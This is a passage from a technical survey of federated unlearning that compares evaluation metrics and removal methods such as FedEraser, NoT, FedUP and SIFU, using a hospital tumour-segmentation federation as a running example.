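Without the second inequality, removal could avoid results that retraining would often give. If retraining leads to solution A or solution B with equal probability, and removal always leads to A, the first inequality holds for $\varepsilon=1$, since 1 is less than 2.7 × 0.5. The second fails for any small $\delta$, because removal never leads to B.

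A guarantee for single records gives less protection to a person who has several. In differential privacy with $\delta=0$, six records multiply $\varepsilon$ by six, so our patient's factor of 2.7 becomes about 400. Liu, Hu and colleagues also note that protecting a person is more complicated than protecting individual records. A certificate is therefore informative only if it specifies whether it covers one scan, all of a patient's scans or a whole hospital.

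Approximate removal aims to match the retrained reference, but without such a proof. Papers use these terms differently. Ng and colleagues also call certified methods approximate, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues use "certified removal" to mean that whoever requested the removal can verify it. Some algorithms meet the mathematical definition, but the great majority of methods for neural networks have only test results to support them.

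Those results depend on the reference that researchers choose. In *Split Federated Unlearning*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which participants run the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. They trained a model on handwritten digits, with ten participants who each had digits that nobody else had. After full retraining without one participant, the model recognised none of that participant's digits. When they retrained only the participants' layers and left the server's unchanged, it still recognised 97%. A method could match this partially retrained model perfectly and have forgotten almost nothing. Chen and colleagues use partial retraining to study the effects of restricting which layers are retrained, and keep full retraining as the ideal.

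### How the usual measures can mislead

The most obvious test is accuracy on the forget data, meaning the share of removed examples that the model still gets right. The target is the retrained reference model's accuracy on the same examples, which is zero only if nothing in the retained data resembles what was removed. It was zero in the digit experiment but will be far higher in most federations.

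Accuracy on the retained data, or on new data, shows whether removal has damaged the model. It doesn't show forgetting, because the original model would also score well, so it has to be read together with accuracy on the forget data. One method that Chen and colleagues tested on the digits scored 0% on the forget data, the same as full retraining. But it scored only 15% on the retained data, against 90% for retraining, so it had badly damaged the model.

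Membership inference seems closer to what the patient cares about. Another method in the same comparison had a membership-inference score of 48%, against 52% for retraining. Both are close to the 50% that guessing achieves in a balanced test, but the model still correctly classified 95% of the digits it was supposed to have forgotten. It had probably never treated its training digits very differently from new ones, so the attack would have failed before removal too. A failed attack is evidence of forgetting only if the same attack worked on the original model. A score far below 50% isn't a good sign either, because an attacker can reverse the test's answers. An average over thousands of records can also hide one patient whom the attack identifies every time.

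Another common measure is the distance between two models' parameters. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Federated Unlearning*, describe it as the primary metric for how closely a model matches the retrained one, with a smaller distance meaning better unlearning. This makes sense for the toy model with one parameter, but large neural networks can reach equally good results with completely different parameters. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, trained a model with ten participants and then retrained it three times without one of them. The distance was 141.8 between the original and a retrained model and 141.9 between two retrained models, so by this measure leaving the original model unchanged is as good as retraining it.

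Some researchers instead add a hidden trigger to the forget data, teach the model to respond to it, and check whether the response disappears. Wei and colleagues found this test too easy to pass. When they simply continued training with the other nine participants, the model soon forgot the trigger, but its accuracy on ordinary forget data fell only slightly. The other participants' data contradict the trigger but support much of what the model learned from ordinary photographs.

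### What a retrained model still knows

The retraining experiment by Wei and colleagues also shows what accuracy to expect after genuine forgetting. It used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as ships and cats. The original model recognised 99.4% of the photographs held by the participant who was to leave. The three models retrained without that participant still recognised between 79% and 80.5% of them, because they had learned what ships and cats look like from the other nine participants' photographs. They recognised 74% to 75% of entirely new photographs.

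An unlearned model that scored 20% on the same photographs would therefore have lost knowledge it was allowed to keep, rather than forgotten more thoroughly than the retrained models. Wei and colleagues saw a milder case when they varied how their method chose which parameters to reset. One variant scored 86% on the forget data, where retraining gave 90%, and its accuracy on new photographs dropped from 75% to 70%. In a tumour model, this kind of damage could harm patients whose scans resemble the deleted ones. It could also compromise privacy, since unusually poor performance on one hospital's scans reveals which hospital has left.

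The 90% figure is suspicious. Every participant in the test had a similar mix of photographs, so retrained models should have done about equally well on the leaver's photographs and on new ones. A likely explanation is that some photographs had gone to more than one participant. If each participant had drawn a tenth of the collection independently, about 61% of the leaver's photographs would also have been held by somebody else, which would produce roughly the 90% figure. Similarly, if a patient had scans at two hospitals, a model retrained without one hospital's data would still have trained on her scans from the other.

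Overall accuracy also hides large differences between individual examples. Wei and colleagues give each one a memorisation score:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\Pr[\text{original model is right on }x]-\Pr[\text{retrained model is right on }x]$$

They estimate the second probability by averaging over three retrained models. A score near 0 means a model gets the example right (or wrong) whether or not it trained on the forget data. A score near 1 means it gets the example right only if it trained on them. Wei and colleagues then rank the leaver's examples by score and compare accuracy group by group. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an uneven mix of categories across the ten participants. FedAU is an earlier method that gives the forget data random labels, and FedMemPrune is Wei and colleagues' own method.

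| Leaver's photographs | Retrained reference | FedAU | FedMemPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 5% | 12% | 77% | 24% |
| Next 5% | 21% | 67% | 28% |
| Next 5% | 26% | 69% | 40% |
| Next 5% | 42% | 69% | 48% |
| Remaining 80% | 92% | 85% | 89% |
| All | 80% | 82% | 80% |

FedAU looks almost as good as retraining on the bottom row, but it has forgotten the wrong things. It still recognises most of the photographs that retrained models usually get wrong, and it does worse than they do on photographs it could have learned to recognise from anyone's data.

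The contrast in the top row may be somewhat exaggerated. If the three models used for the ranking also supplied the reference scores, some photographs are in the top group only because those runs happened to get them wrong, and a newly retrained model would score above 12%. Wei and colleagues also found that retrained models often make different predictions for the same photograph, so a single retraining run is a poor guide to what a model should predict for one record.

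### Forgetting only what was memorised

Wei and colleagues propose that unlearning should remove what the model memorised from the forget data and keep what the retained data also support. They argue that removing shared patterns makes the model less accurate in general and is unfair to the remaining participants whose data most resemble the leaver's, since they lose the most. They also say it is pointless, because the model will learn the same patterns again as soon as training resumes.

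Their goal is still to match the retrained reference. In their analysis, training without the forget data removes both the information that only those data contained and the information that arises only from combining them with the retained data. They argue that the second is negligible, using an approximation that works for small changes to a model. Their own measurements cast some doubt on this, because the original and retrained models are not a small change apart. When they moved the original model step by step towards a retrained one, its error first rose sharply and fell only when it was close to the retrained model. The close match in the table supports the proposal better than the theory does, but it comes from classifiers of small photographs.

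Two patients in the tumour federation could have very different memorisation scores, as these invented figures show. The first has a common tumour that looks like hundreds of others. The original model outlines it correctly 98% of the time and retrained models 96% of the time, so her score is 0.02. The second has a rare condition that appears in nobody else's scans. The original model also outlines it correctly 98% of the time, but retrained models do so only 10% of the time, so the score is 0.88.

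The proposal would change almost nothing for the first patient, which seems right for the outline of her tumour, since retraining would hardly affect how well the model draws it either. But her score measures only whether the model is correct. The original model might be noticeably more confident about her scans than a retrained one, and membership inference could exploit that difference even if both draw the same outline. Wei and colleagues report no membership-inference results, so their study does not establish that low-scoring examples are safe. The EDPB's test for anonymity applies to each person separately, so a hospital could not refuse her request based on a low score alone.

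The second patient has much more to gain from removal. Scans like hers are the ones an attacker could most plausibly detect or reconstruct, and the result of a test that averages over the whole hospital would barely change if the model forgot them. Forgetting them properly also harms the next patient with the same condition, who will get a worse outline. Full retraining causes the same harm, so a removal method that avoided that harm would not have removed what the model learned from her.

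The score would be misleading if the second patient also had scans at another hospital and the federation removed only those at the first. Retrained models would learn her condition from the remaining scans, so her score would fall towards zero and the information about her in the model would count as shared knowledge, although all of it came from her. The measure works for a person only if the forget data include all of that person's records. It also requires the federation to retrain the model several times for each request, so it is useful for comparing methods in research but not for answering the patient's letter.

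## Removing a participant's influence without full retraining

Full retraining gives the right result by definition, so the case for any other method depends on how much time and computation retraining takes. It takes about as much as the original training. In *Federated Unlearning* (2020), twenty simulated participants took 3,380 seconds to train a classifier of small photographs, and the nineteen who remained after one left took 3,010 seconds to retrain it.

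In a medical example closer to that of the ten hospitals, Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025, *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*) trained a network for 500 rounds to outline the prostate in MRI scans from six providers. The network has about 7.6 million parameters, so each update is about 30 MB at four bytes per parameter. If the tenth hospital left and the other nine repeated those 500 rounds, they would upload about 137 GB in total, which they could manage. Reserving computing time and staying available for all 500 rounds would be a greater burden.

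The first methods for avoiding full retraining, from 2020 to 2022, either replay a saved record of the training or have the departing participant reverse its own learning. Most newer methods don't need the saved record, and some also don't need the departing participant to take part.

### Replaying the saved updates

The 2020 paper introduced FedEraser, which its developers describe as the first method for removing a participant from a federated model. Subtracting a departed participant's updates fails because the others had reacted to them. FedEraser therefore recalculates the others' updates, but with less work than the first time:

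1. During the original training, the coordinator saves every participant's update at regular intervals, for example every second round.
2. When somebody leaves, the coordinator goes back to the initial model, which nobody's data have influenced yet, and applies the remaining participants' first saved updates unchanged.
3. The remaining participants train the resulting model briefly, for example with half the usual number of passes through their data, and send back fresh updates.
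4. The coordinator stretches or shrinks each fresh update to the length of the saved one, averages the results and adds them to the model. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next saved round.

The correction in step 4 is

$$\tilde{\Delta}_t^{k}=\lVert\Delta_t^{k}\rVert\,\frac{\hat{\Delta}_t^{k}}{\lVert\hat{\Delta}_t^{k}\rVert}$$

where $\Delta_t^k$ is the update that participant $k$ sent in round $t$ of the original training, $\hat{\Delta}_t^k$ is the fresh one, and the double bars stand for length. If the saved update for two parameters was (3, 4), its length is 5. A fresh update of (0.6, −0.8) has length 1, so the corrected update is (3, −4). A short training run is enough to show in which direction a participant would now move the model, and the saved update shows how far a full one went.

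Replaying every second round with half the local training should take a quarter of the time of full retraining, and the measured speed-up was 3.4 to 4.8 times on four datasets. Saving only every tenth round increased the speed-up to about 12 times, but accuracy on the departed participant's data also rose, and the developers suspected that more of the participant's influence had survived. That is plausible for their census records, where accuracy on new data fell slightly. On their shopping records, however, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points on both the departed participant's data and new data, which suggests that the model had improved overall.

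The one-parameter toy model shows how the correction can carry some of C's influence into the new model through the saved update lengths. In round two, A and B each sent an update of −0.75, but only because C had pulled the model up to 1.5. In the replay, the model stays at 0, where A and B have nothing to correct. If randomness in training still produced a fresh update of 0.001, the formula would scale it up to the saved length of 0.75.

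Later tests also cast doubt on the speed-up. In *NoT*, Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues (2025) found that FedEraser saved less than 1% of the traffic of retraining when the departing participant had been there since the first round, because the replay then has to start from the beginning. In *FedUP*, Nan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that FedEraser took 1,587 seconds on small photographs, compared with 936 for retraining, although FedEraser was faster on news articles.

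The archive creates its own problems. For ten hospitals, 500 rounds and the prostate network, saving every second round would take about 76 GB. Khalil and colleagues left FedEraser out of their tests with larger networks because of the storage it needs. Mora and colleagues also object that the coordinator must be able to link each saved update to the participant that sent it, whereas federated systems normally discard updates after use. Since updates can reveal training data, the archive may itself contain personal data that someone later asks to have deleted.

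Much of this archive seems unnecessary. After the first replayed round, the formula uses only the length of each saved update. FedEraser keeps the full updates, but the coordinator could instead keep only these lengths, or each hospital could store its own lengths and rescale its new updates itself.

Wu and colleagues' distillation method also relies on saved updates. It subtracts the departed participant's updates, then repairs the damage to the model by training it to imitate the original on unlabelled public data. The remaining participants don't have to do any work, but Mora and colleagues doubt that suitable public data are often available. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* adds that a model trained by imitation often inherits the signals that membership inference exploits.

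Researchers still build on FedEraser despite newer alternatives. *Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its replay for devices connected to a mobile base station. They divide bandwidth, transmission power and processor speed among the remaining devices so that the replay finishes as soon as possible. Their estimate of how many rounds this takes assumes that the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) has a single lowest point, which is generally not true of neural networks.

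### Reversing the learning at the departing participant

Another paper with the main title *Federated Unlearning*, by Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), proposes a method that does not require the coordinator to keep an archive. Training lowers the loss on a participant's data, so the departing participant raises it again by moving the parameters in the opposite direction. It is hard to know when to stop, because the usual loss functions have no upper limit and after enough steps the model is no better than a random one.

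Halimi and colleagues therefore keep the model within a set distance of a reference, the average of the other participants' latest local models. The departing participant $i$ can calculate this reference without seeing any of those models. If all $N$ participants hold equal amounts of data, it is

$$w_{\text{ref}}=\frac{N\,w_T-w_T^{i}}{N-1}$$

where $w_T$ is the final shared model and $w_T^i$ is the departing participant's own last contribution to it. Starting from the reference, the participant then looks for the model that solves

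$$\max_{w}\;F_i(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w-w_{\text{ref}}\rVert\le\delta$$

where $F_i$ is the loss on its own data. Whenever a step leads further than $\delta$ from the reference, the participant moves the model back to the nearest permitted point. It then sends the result to the coordinator, and the others train it for a few rounds to repair the damage.

In the toy model, the shared parameter stood at 2.25 after two rounds and C's last local model at 5.25. The reference is (3 × 2.25 − 5.25) / 2 = 0.75, which is where A and B had ended up. Retraining would give 0, but the reference is higher because A and B had started the round from a model that C had influenced. C's loss rises as the parameter moves away from C's target of 9, so C lowers the parameter as far below the reference as $\delta$ allows. If $\delta$ is 0.75, the parameter ends at 0, and if $\delta$ is 3, it ends at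 −2.25. In a real network, nobody knows the right distance. Halimi and colleagues used a third of the average distance between the reference and random models, and relied on the others' training to make up for errors.

Their method needed 1.8 to 24 times less traffic than retraining to reach a given accuracy, depending on the data and the test. In these tests, most of the departing participant's images either contained a planted trigger or were mirror images. Wei and colleagues found that planted triggers are easier to remove than what a model learns from ordinary images.

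The departing hospital needs its scans for this, so it can't delete them first. If it is leaving because it has lost its legal basis for using them, it would have to process them once more to remove their influence on the model. Khalil and colleagues give this dependence on the data to be forgotten as a reason to look for other methods.

### Negating the last update

Mora and colleagues' method of 2025 also works against the departing participant's own learning, but keeps its training routine unchanged. The participant joins one last round and trains the model in the usual way. The coordinator then reverses the sign of its update and enlarges it:

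$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\Delta^{+}-\eta_u\,\Delta^{-}$$

Here $\Delta^{+}$ is the remaining participants' contribution to the average, $\Delta^{-}$ is the departing participant's, and $\eta_u$ is the enlargement factor. The coordinator can also hold a special round for the departing participant alone, in which case $\Delta^{+}$ is zero. Mora and colleagues used a factor of 20 in ordinary rounds and 2 in special ones. With ten equally weighted participants, both settings multiply the departing participant's update by 2, because its weight is one tenth in an ordinary round and one in a special round.

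Unlike the subtraction that fails in the toy example, this method uses a new update calculated from the current model. It also avoids the runaway loss that Halimi and colleagues had to contain, because ordinary training produces the update and the coordinator then reverses it. Choosing the factor is still a problem. With the parameter at 2.25, C's new update would be 3.375, and a special round with a factor of 2 would take the parameter to −4.5. The correct factor would be two thirds, but the coordinator could not work that out from C's update.

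On the prostate scans, the method needed about 42 further rounds to match the retrained model's score on new scans, while retraining took 500. On the departed provider's scans, the original model scored 88.9, the retrained model 73.3 and the unlearned model 76.7, so about a fifth of the difference between the original and retrained models remained. Mora and colleagues also removed two participants at once from image classifiers. Halimi and colleagues' method does not readily allow this because each removal depends on a different reference model.

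However, Mora and colleagues chose the factor by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones, and stopped the repair when accuracy on new data passed that of the retrained model. A federation that wants to avoid retraining would have no retrained model to compare with. The researchers report that a fairly wide range of factors works well, so the exact choice matters less, but the hospitals would still have to decide when to stop the repair.

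### Disrupting the model and training on

Khalil and colleagues' method NoT, also from 2025, requires only a request from the departing participant. The coordinator multiplies all parameters in the model's first layer by −1, and the remaining participants continue training. If a participant wants only some records removed, it stays and trains on its other records.

The later layers of a network learn to use the output of earlier ones. In an image model, for example, the first layer detects simple features such as edges, and later layers combine them into shapes. Reversing the signs of the first layer's parameters gives the later layers input they can't process correctly, so the loss jumps and further training changes them substantially. The reversed layer still detects edges, but with light and dark exchanged, so the model can recover sooner than one that starts with random parameters. Khalil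 and colleagues prove a version of this for some types of network. For networks that set negative intermediate values to zero, a very common design, they only conjecture that it holds approximately.

Their experiments show that the reversal does more than further training alone. After nine participants continued training without the tenth, a model that sorts pictures into 101 categories still recognised 94% of the tenth's training pictures. When the coordinator reversed the first layer beforehand, the figure was 51%, close to the 48% of a retrained model. Replacing the layer with random numbers worked little better than further training alone.

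In that experiment, NoT needed less than half the traffic of retraining, but with a small network and 100 categories it saved only about 4%. With a larger network on the same 100 categories, the model still recognised 72% of the departed participant's pictures after NoT, compared with 60% after retraining. Khalil and colleagues tested only image classifiers on fairly small collections, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model that outlines tumours.

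Mora and colleagues object that NoT produces the same model whichever participant leaves. This is true of the reversal itself, so the training that follows has to remove everything specific to the departed hospital. NoT is better understood as retraining with a head start than as removing a particular contribution, and how much the model forgets depends on how long the remaining hospitals train it.

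*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) proposes disrupting the model more selectively. Participants calculate how sharply the loss curves when each parameter changes, once for the forget data and once for all data. The squared ratio of the two is used to score how much the parameter reveals about whether the forget data were part of training. The coordinator then resets the highest-scoring parameters to their values before training. In one test, each participant held one category of photographs that nobody else had, and resetting about 4% of the parameters removed most of the model's ability to recognise the departed participant's pictures. However, accuracy on new photographs was 60%, compared with 73% after retraining.

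### A filter over unchanged parameters

Nan and colleagues' FedUP, from June 2026, is much faster than any of these. Its developers report 6.3 seconds for removing a participant from a classifier of small photographs, compared with 936 for retraining, and 11.5 MB of traffic instead of 1,538 MB. The speed comes from leaving the model's parameters as they are. FedUP works as follows:

1. The remaining participants run their retained data through all but the last part of the model, which turns each example into a list of numbers describing its features.
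2. They group similar examples of each class, average the features in each group, add random noise to the averages and upload them.
3. The coordinator trains a small extra network on these averages and inserts it before the last part of the model. This filter learns to reproduce the features it receives and to keep the final classifications correct.

Nan and colleagues expect the filter to pass retained knowledge and block the rest, but it trains only on retained data, so it never learns what to block. It may distort features unlike anything in the retained data. But if a hospital left the federation, its scans of a common tumour would look much like other hospitals' scans and would probably pass through almost unchanged. The main test of participant removal was easier than this case because the departing participant had given its examples wrong labels, which conflicted with the retained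 data.

The filter leaves the underlying model unchanged, so anyone who takes it out gets the original model back. This is a serious defect for erasure, though Nan and colleagues present it as an advantage. All ten hospitals hold the full parameters, and any of them could remove the filter or read the features before they reach it. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* similarly argues that when a method forces a model into wrong answers, the model may still contain the memorised information and remain open to reconstruction and membership inference. Nan and colleagues' membership-inference results are mixed. On their hardest image collection, the risk score was 0.69 with the filter and 0.26 after retraining, but in another test the filtered model had the lower score.

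If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it could still use a filter as a stopgap, like the output filtering that the CNIL accepts until the next retraining.

The remaining participants also give up some privacy. If one hospital withdrew its patients' data, the other nine would upload new information about their own patients. When a whole participant leaves, FedUP forms 80 groups for every 100 examples of a class, so at least 60 of the groups contain a single example. The average of such a group is one patient's features, protected only by the noise. Nan and colleagues aim for a differential-privacy guarantee with $\varepsilon$ of about 10. Even in theory, this allows an outcome to be about 22,000 times as likely with a given record as without it.

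### Storage, cooperation and secure aggregation

Methods that rely on a departing hospital's help are of little use if the hospital has closed, lost interest or quarrelled with the other participants, or if it is leaving because they suspect it of sabotage.

| Method | Stored in advance | Who must take part in removal | If the departing participant is offline | Works with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
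| FedEraser | All participants' updates, at intervals | The others, for every saved round | No difference | No |
| Halimi and colleagues | The departing participant's last local model | The departing participant, then the others | Removal fails | Only for the others' training |
| Negated updates | Nothing | The departing participant for one round, then the others | Removal fails | Possibly, in an ordinary round |
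| NoT | Nothing | The others | No difference | Yes, in principle |
| Selective reset | The initial model | Everyone | Fails unless it sent its calculations in advance | Not for the departing participant's calculations |
| FedUP | Nothing | The others, for one upload | No difference | No |

A hostile participant can do more damage than an absent one. In Halimi and colleagues' method, the departing participant supplies the model that everyone else continues training, and the coordinator cannot tell whether it tried to unlearn anything. With negated updates in an ordinary round, the coordinator multiplies whatever the participant sends by −20, so a hostile participant's update has twenty times its usual weight. FedEraser, NoT and FedUP do not involve the departed participant in the removal, so it cannot sabotage the process, although any of the remaining participants could still interfere.

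Most of the last column is inferred from how the methods work. Mora and colleagues state that negated updates fit existing security mechanisms, but they report no test with secure aggregation. The two should work together if the departing participant reverses and enlarges its own update before masking it, because the coordinator then needs only the sum. In a special round with one participant, however, the sum is that participant's update, so masking does not hide it. FedEraser needs the length of each update and FedUP needs separate averages from each participant, and the coordinator cannot get either from a sum.

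NoT is the best fit for phones, because an owner who wants to leave only has to stay out of further training, and the coordinator doesn't need to know which updates came from that phone. But the model would never recover if the coordinator negated the first layer's weights every time somebody opted out, so the coordinator would have to process requests in batches. In Khalil and colleagues' tests, the method still worked when as many as nine of ten participants left at once.

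A patient who wants six scans removed has fewer options. FedEraser's saved updates combine the effects of all her hospital's scans, and Halimi and colleagues designed their method for entire datasets. NoT, the selective reset and FedUP can all remove individual records. Khalil and colleagues had every participant drop a random tenth of its data. The resulting model recognised 50% of the dropped pictures, against 48% for a retrained model. Mora and colleagues say that negated updates can also remove individual records, presumably with a last round on the six scans alone, but they tested only the removal of whole participants.

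### Who pays for a departure

In almost all of these methods, the remaining participants do most of the work of removal. Halimi and colleagues note that these participants "are not incentivized to help the target client in unlearning", and so count the reduced burden on them as an advantage of their approach. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' wireless network, the remaining devices use their battery power for the replay. A hospital that gains nothing from another hospital's departure could reasonably put the task off, which would stall the removal even if the coordinator were willing.

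The federation's founding agreement can make help with removals a condition of membership. During training, the hospitals would run further rounds anyway, so repairing the model after a negated update or a reversed layer adds relatively little to their work. Once the model is finished, any additional rounds benefit only the participant who left.

With any removal method, the remaining participants lose the benefit of the deleted data. On the prostate scans, even full retraining without one provider's data lowered the average score on new scans from 86.5 to 82.7.

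## Removal methods with a mathematical guarantee

None of the methods described so far has a usable proof of how close its result is to the retrained reference. To get one, a federation can add noise to the model after a request, design the system so that it can discard a contribution, or limit everyone's influence from the start of training. All three require preparation before anyone asks for deletion, and each proof depends on assumptions that a real federation may not meet.

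### Returning to a checkpoint and adding noise

A coordinator that goes back to the initial model and trains again without the departed participant is simply retraining. *SIFU*, short for sequential informed federated unlearning, goes back only as far as necessary. In every round, the coordinator calculates how much each participant changed the average update:

$$\Delta_c(s)=\lVert\omega_{\text{all}}(s)-\omega_{-c}(s)\rVert$$

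Here $\omega_{\text{all}}(s)$ is the average update in round $s$, and $\omega_{-c}(s)$ is what the average would have been without participant $c$. From these differences the coordinator calculates an upper limit on how far $c$ can have moved the model after $n$ rounds:

$$\Psi(n,c)=\sum_{s=1}^{n}B^{(n-s)K}\,\Delta_c(s)$$

$K$ is the number of training steps that each participant takes per round. $B$ describes whether further training shrinks an early difference between two models ($B$ below 1) or magnifies it ($B$ above 1). When a participant leaves, removal works as follows:

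1. The coordinator decides how strict the guarantee should be and how much noise the model can tolerate. Together, these determine the largest $\Psi$ that the noise can hide.
2. It goes back to the last saved model for which the departing participant's $\Psi$ is within that limit.
3. It adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter.
4. The remaining participants train the noisy model until it performs well again. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because they don't use the departed participant's data.

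The guarantee is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified removal, except that the retrained model used for comparison has the same noise added. The guarantee still holds for those who left earlier when others leave later.

In the toy model, C raised the average update by 1.5 in both rounds, from 0 to 1.5 in the first and from −0.75 to 0.75 in the second. Every training step halves the distance between any two models, so $B$ is 0.5 and $\Psi$ is 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 2.25. This is exactly how far the model was from the retrained value of 0. With $B=1$, the limit would be 3, which is safe but higher than necessary.

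The value of $B$ depends on the shape of the loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training cannot get stuck in a low point that isn't the lowest. $B$ is exactly 1 for convex losses in general, but below 1 if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that the bowl curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount. Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which $B$ is above 1 and the limit soon grows too large to be useful. Even if $B$ were only 1.01, with five steps per round, the formula would multiply a difference from the first of 500 rounds by about 60 billion, and the coordinator would have to go back to the beginning.

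SIFU's tests nevertheless used $B=1$ for neural networks. The actual distance, measured in many training runs, never exceeded the limit, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold in other runs. The proof also assumes that every participant takes part in every round, whereas the tests sampled between 5 and 20 of 100 participants per round.

SIFU was 52% faster than retraining on average, while FedEraser needed 12% more rounds than retraining. But SIFU's guarantee in these tests was weak, with $\varepsilon=10$ and $\delta=0.01$. In the worst case, an attacker could detect 81% of departed participants at this noise level, with false alarms for only 1% of retrained models. SIFU's noise formula comes from differential privacy, where the proof covers only $\varepsilon$ below 1. At $\varepsilon=10$, an exact calculation gives a $\delta$ of about 0.04 instead of 0.01. A guarantee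 with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.00001$ would require about 31 times as much noise, or a return to a much earlier round.

The method needs to store only one number per participant per round and one saved model per participant. Participants can also calculate their own $\Delta_c$ from the shared model and their local one, so the method can work with secure aggregation. The coordinator then has to trust these numbers, and a participant that reported too low a value would invalidate its own certificate.

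Another approach adds noise to the final model instead of going back to an earlier one. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) proves guarantees for both approaches with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. Continuing training from the final model has the tighter bound for strongly convex losses, but going back always takes less computation than retraining. In SIFU's tests, adding the required noise to the final model damaged the harder image classifiers so much that they never regained the target accuracy.

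### Correcting models that have no coordinator

A peer-to-peer federation has no coordinator, so there is no central checkpoint to restore when a record must be deleted, and the record has already influenced models several steps away. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, avoid tracing this influence. If the network is connected and neighbours weight each other equally, repeated averaging leads each of the $N$ participants to contribute $1/N$ to every model, so the same correction works for all of them.

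The participant with the deletion request calculates the correction as

$$\text{correction}=H^{-1}\,\frac{\sum_{z\in U}g_z}{n-m}$$

where $n$ is the number of records it holds, $U$ are the $m$ records to delete, $g_z$ is the gradient for record $z$, and $H$ describes how sharply the loss on its retained records curves in each direction. The gradients show how strongly the deleted records were pulling on the model, and the curvature shows how far the model moves once that pull disappears. Suppose that one participant held all three data points of the toy model, 0, 0 and 9, and its parameter had settled at 3. The gradient for the 9 is −6, two records remain and the curvature is 1, so the correction is −3. It takes the parameter to 0, as retraining would.

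The participant adds noise to the correction and sends it to its neighbours, who pass it on. Everyone adds $1/N$ of the noisy correction to their own model and may then train for one more round.

The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, that participants hold equal amounts of data and all delete the same number of records, and that training has reached the lowest point of the loss. Under these conditions, the error before noise is at most proportional to $(m/n)^2$, where $m$ of each participant's $n$ records are deleted. Deleting 10% of the records instead of 1% therefore requires a hundred times as much noise. Wu, Tao and colleagues show how to extend the method to other convex losses by adding a penalty term, but leave non-convex losses to future work. Storing the curvature for the prostate network, which has 7.6 million parameters, would take about 58 trillion numbers, so the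 researchers use a much smaller approximation that is exact only in special cases.

In the experiments, ten participants each deleted a tenth of their records. The method took about 97% less time than retraining. A simple convex model for handwritten digits reached 86.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 86.3% after retraining. A deep network trained on small photographs, with a different mix of categories at each participant, reached 45.1%, compared with 51.7% after retraining. Membership inference did little better than guessing, but the paper gives no result for the same attack on the original models. It also omits the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ used in the experiments.

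One result suggests that even the convex model did not fully forget the deleted data. When all participants deleted their images of the digit 0, the corrected model scored 84.0% on the test images and the retrained model 77.7%. Zeros make up about a tenth of the usual test set, so the corrected model probably still recognised many of them. Models of this type normally reach about 92% on these digits, which suggests that training had not reached the minimum loss that the proof requires.

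The procedure for removing a whole participant also appears to contain an error. Its correction already accounts for the number of remaining participants, but everyone then applies only $1/N$ of it. With A, B and C as separate participants, the parameter would move from 3 to 2, when it should move to 0.

*Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) studies a different arrangement, in which a single model travels from participant to participant. Whenever the model reaches the participant that requested deletion, that participant takes a noisy step to reverse what the model learned from the deleted data. The others train as usual, without noise. The guarantee covers what any one participant sees, so it does not extend to participants who pool their observations.

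### Systems that can discard a contribution

Removal would be simple if participants never reacted to one another's updates. The ten hospitals could limit this interaction by forming five pairs, each training its own model. They would then combine the five models' outlines of a tumour by majority vote on each pixel. When a hospital leaves, only its partner has to train again, which takes about a ninth of the work of full retraining. The removal is exact whatever the shape of the loss. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this design for centralised training in *Machine Unlearning* (2021).

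The drawback is that each model learns from two hospitals instead of ten, although the hospitals collaborated because they had too little data on their own. The method also saves less retraining as requests accumulate. Ten requests from patients at randomly chosen hospitals would affect 4.5 of the five pairs on average. The pairs must also be completely separate. If they all start from a model already trained on everyone's scans, retraining one pair doesn't remove the patient's influence from that starting model.

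#### Sampling records sparingly

A federation can also keep a single model but make it unlikely that any given record has affected it. Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021) provide the theory in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*. They measure the total variation distance between the results of training with and without a record, which is the most that the record changes the probability of any outcome. If this distance is 0.05, a suitable procedure can keep the existing model 95% of the time and still produce models with exactly the same distribution as retraining.

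Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*, apply this to federated training. The coordinator picks $m$ of $M$ participants at random in each round, and for each training step they pick $b$ of their $n$ records at random. The probability that a given record plays any part in $T$ steps is at most

$$T\cdot\frac{m}{M}\cdot\frac{b}{n}$$

If the record was never used in training, the current model can stay as it is. Otherwise, the federation returns to its state just before the record was first used and retrains from there.

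This suits phones much better than hospitals. If each round involves 1,000 of a million phones, and each phone uses 10 of its 100 records per step, the chance that a given record is used within 500 steps is at most 5%. A hospital with 2,000 scans that takes part in every round and uses 10 scans per step has a 92% chance of using any given scan over the same 500 steps. For the patient with six scans, only about 33 of the 500 steps can be kept on average. If the hospital goes through all its scans in every round, as is common, almost none of the training can be kept.

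A second version of the method adds noise to each update, so an update that used the deleted record may still be valid. The participant replaces the deleted record with another and calculates how probable the saved update would then have been. If the update would have been 80% as probable as before, for example, the participant keeps it with a probability of 80%. When the participant first rejects an update, it corrects that update, and everyone repeats the training from the next step.

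Both versions need a complete training history, but it is small because participants don't compute gradients. They measure how the loss changes in a few random directions and send only each direction's number and the measured slope. Yin and colleagues report that removal takes up to 56.1% less time than retraining. Their proof covers a series of requests only if the requests don't depend on what the model has revealed. This condition fails if, for example, a patient asks for deletion because the model disclosed something about her.

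#### A language model with removable modules

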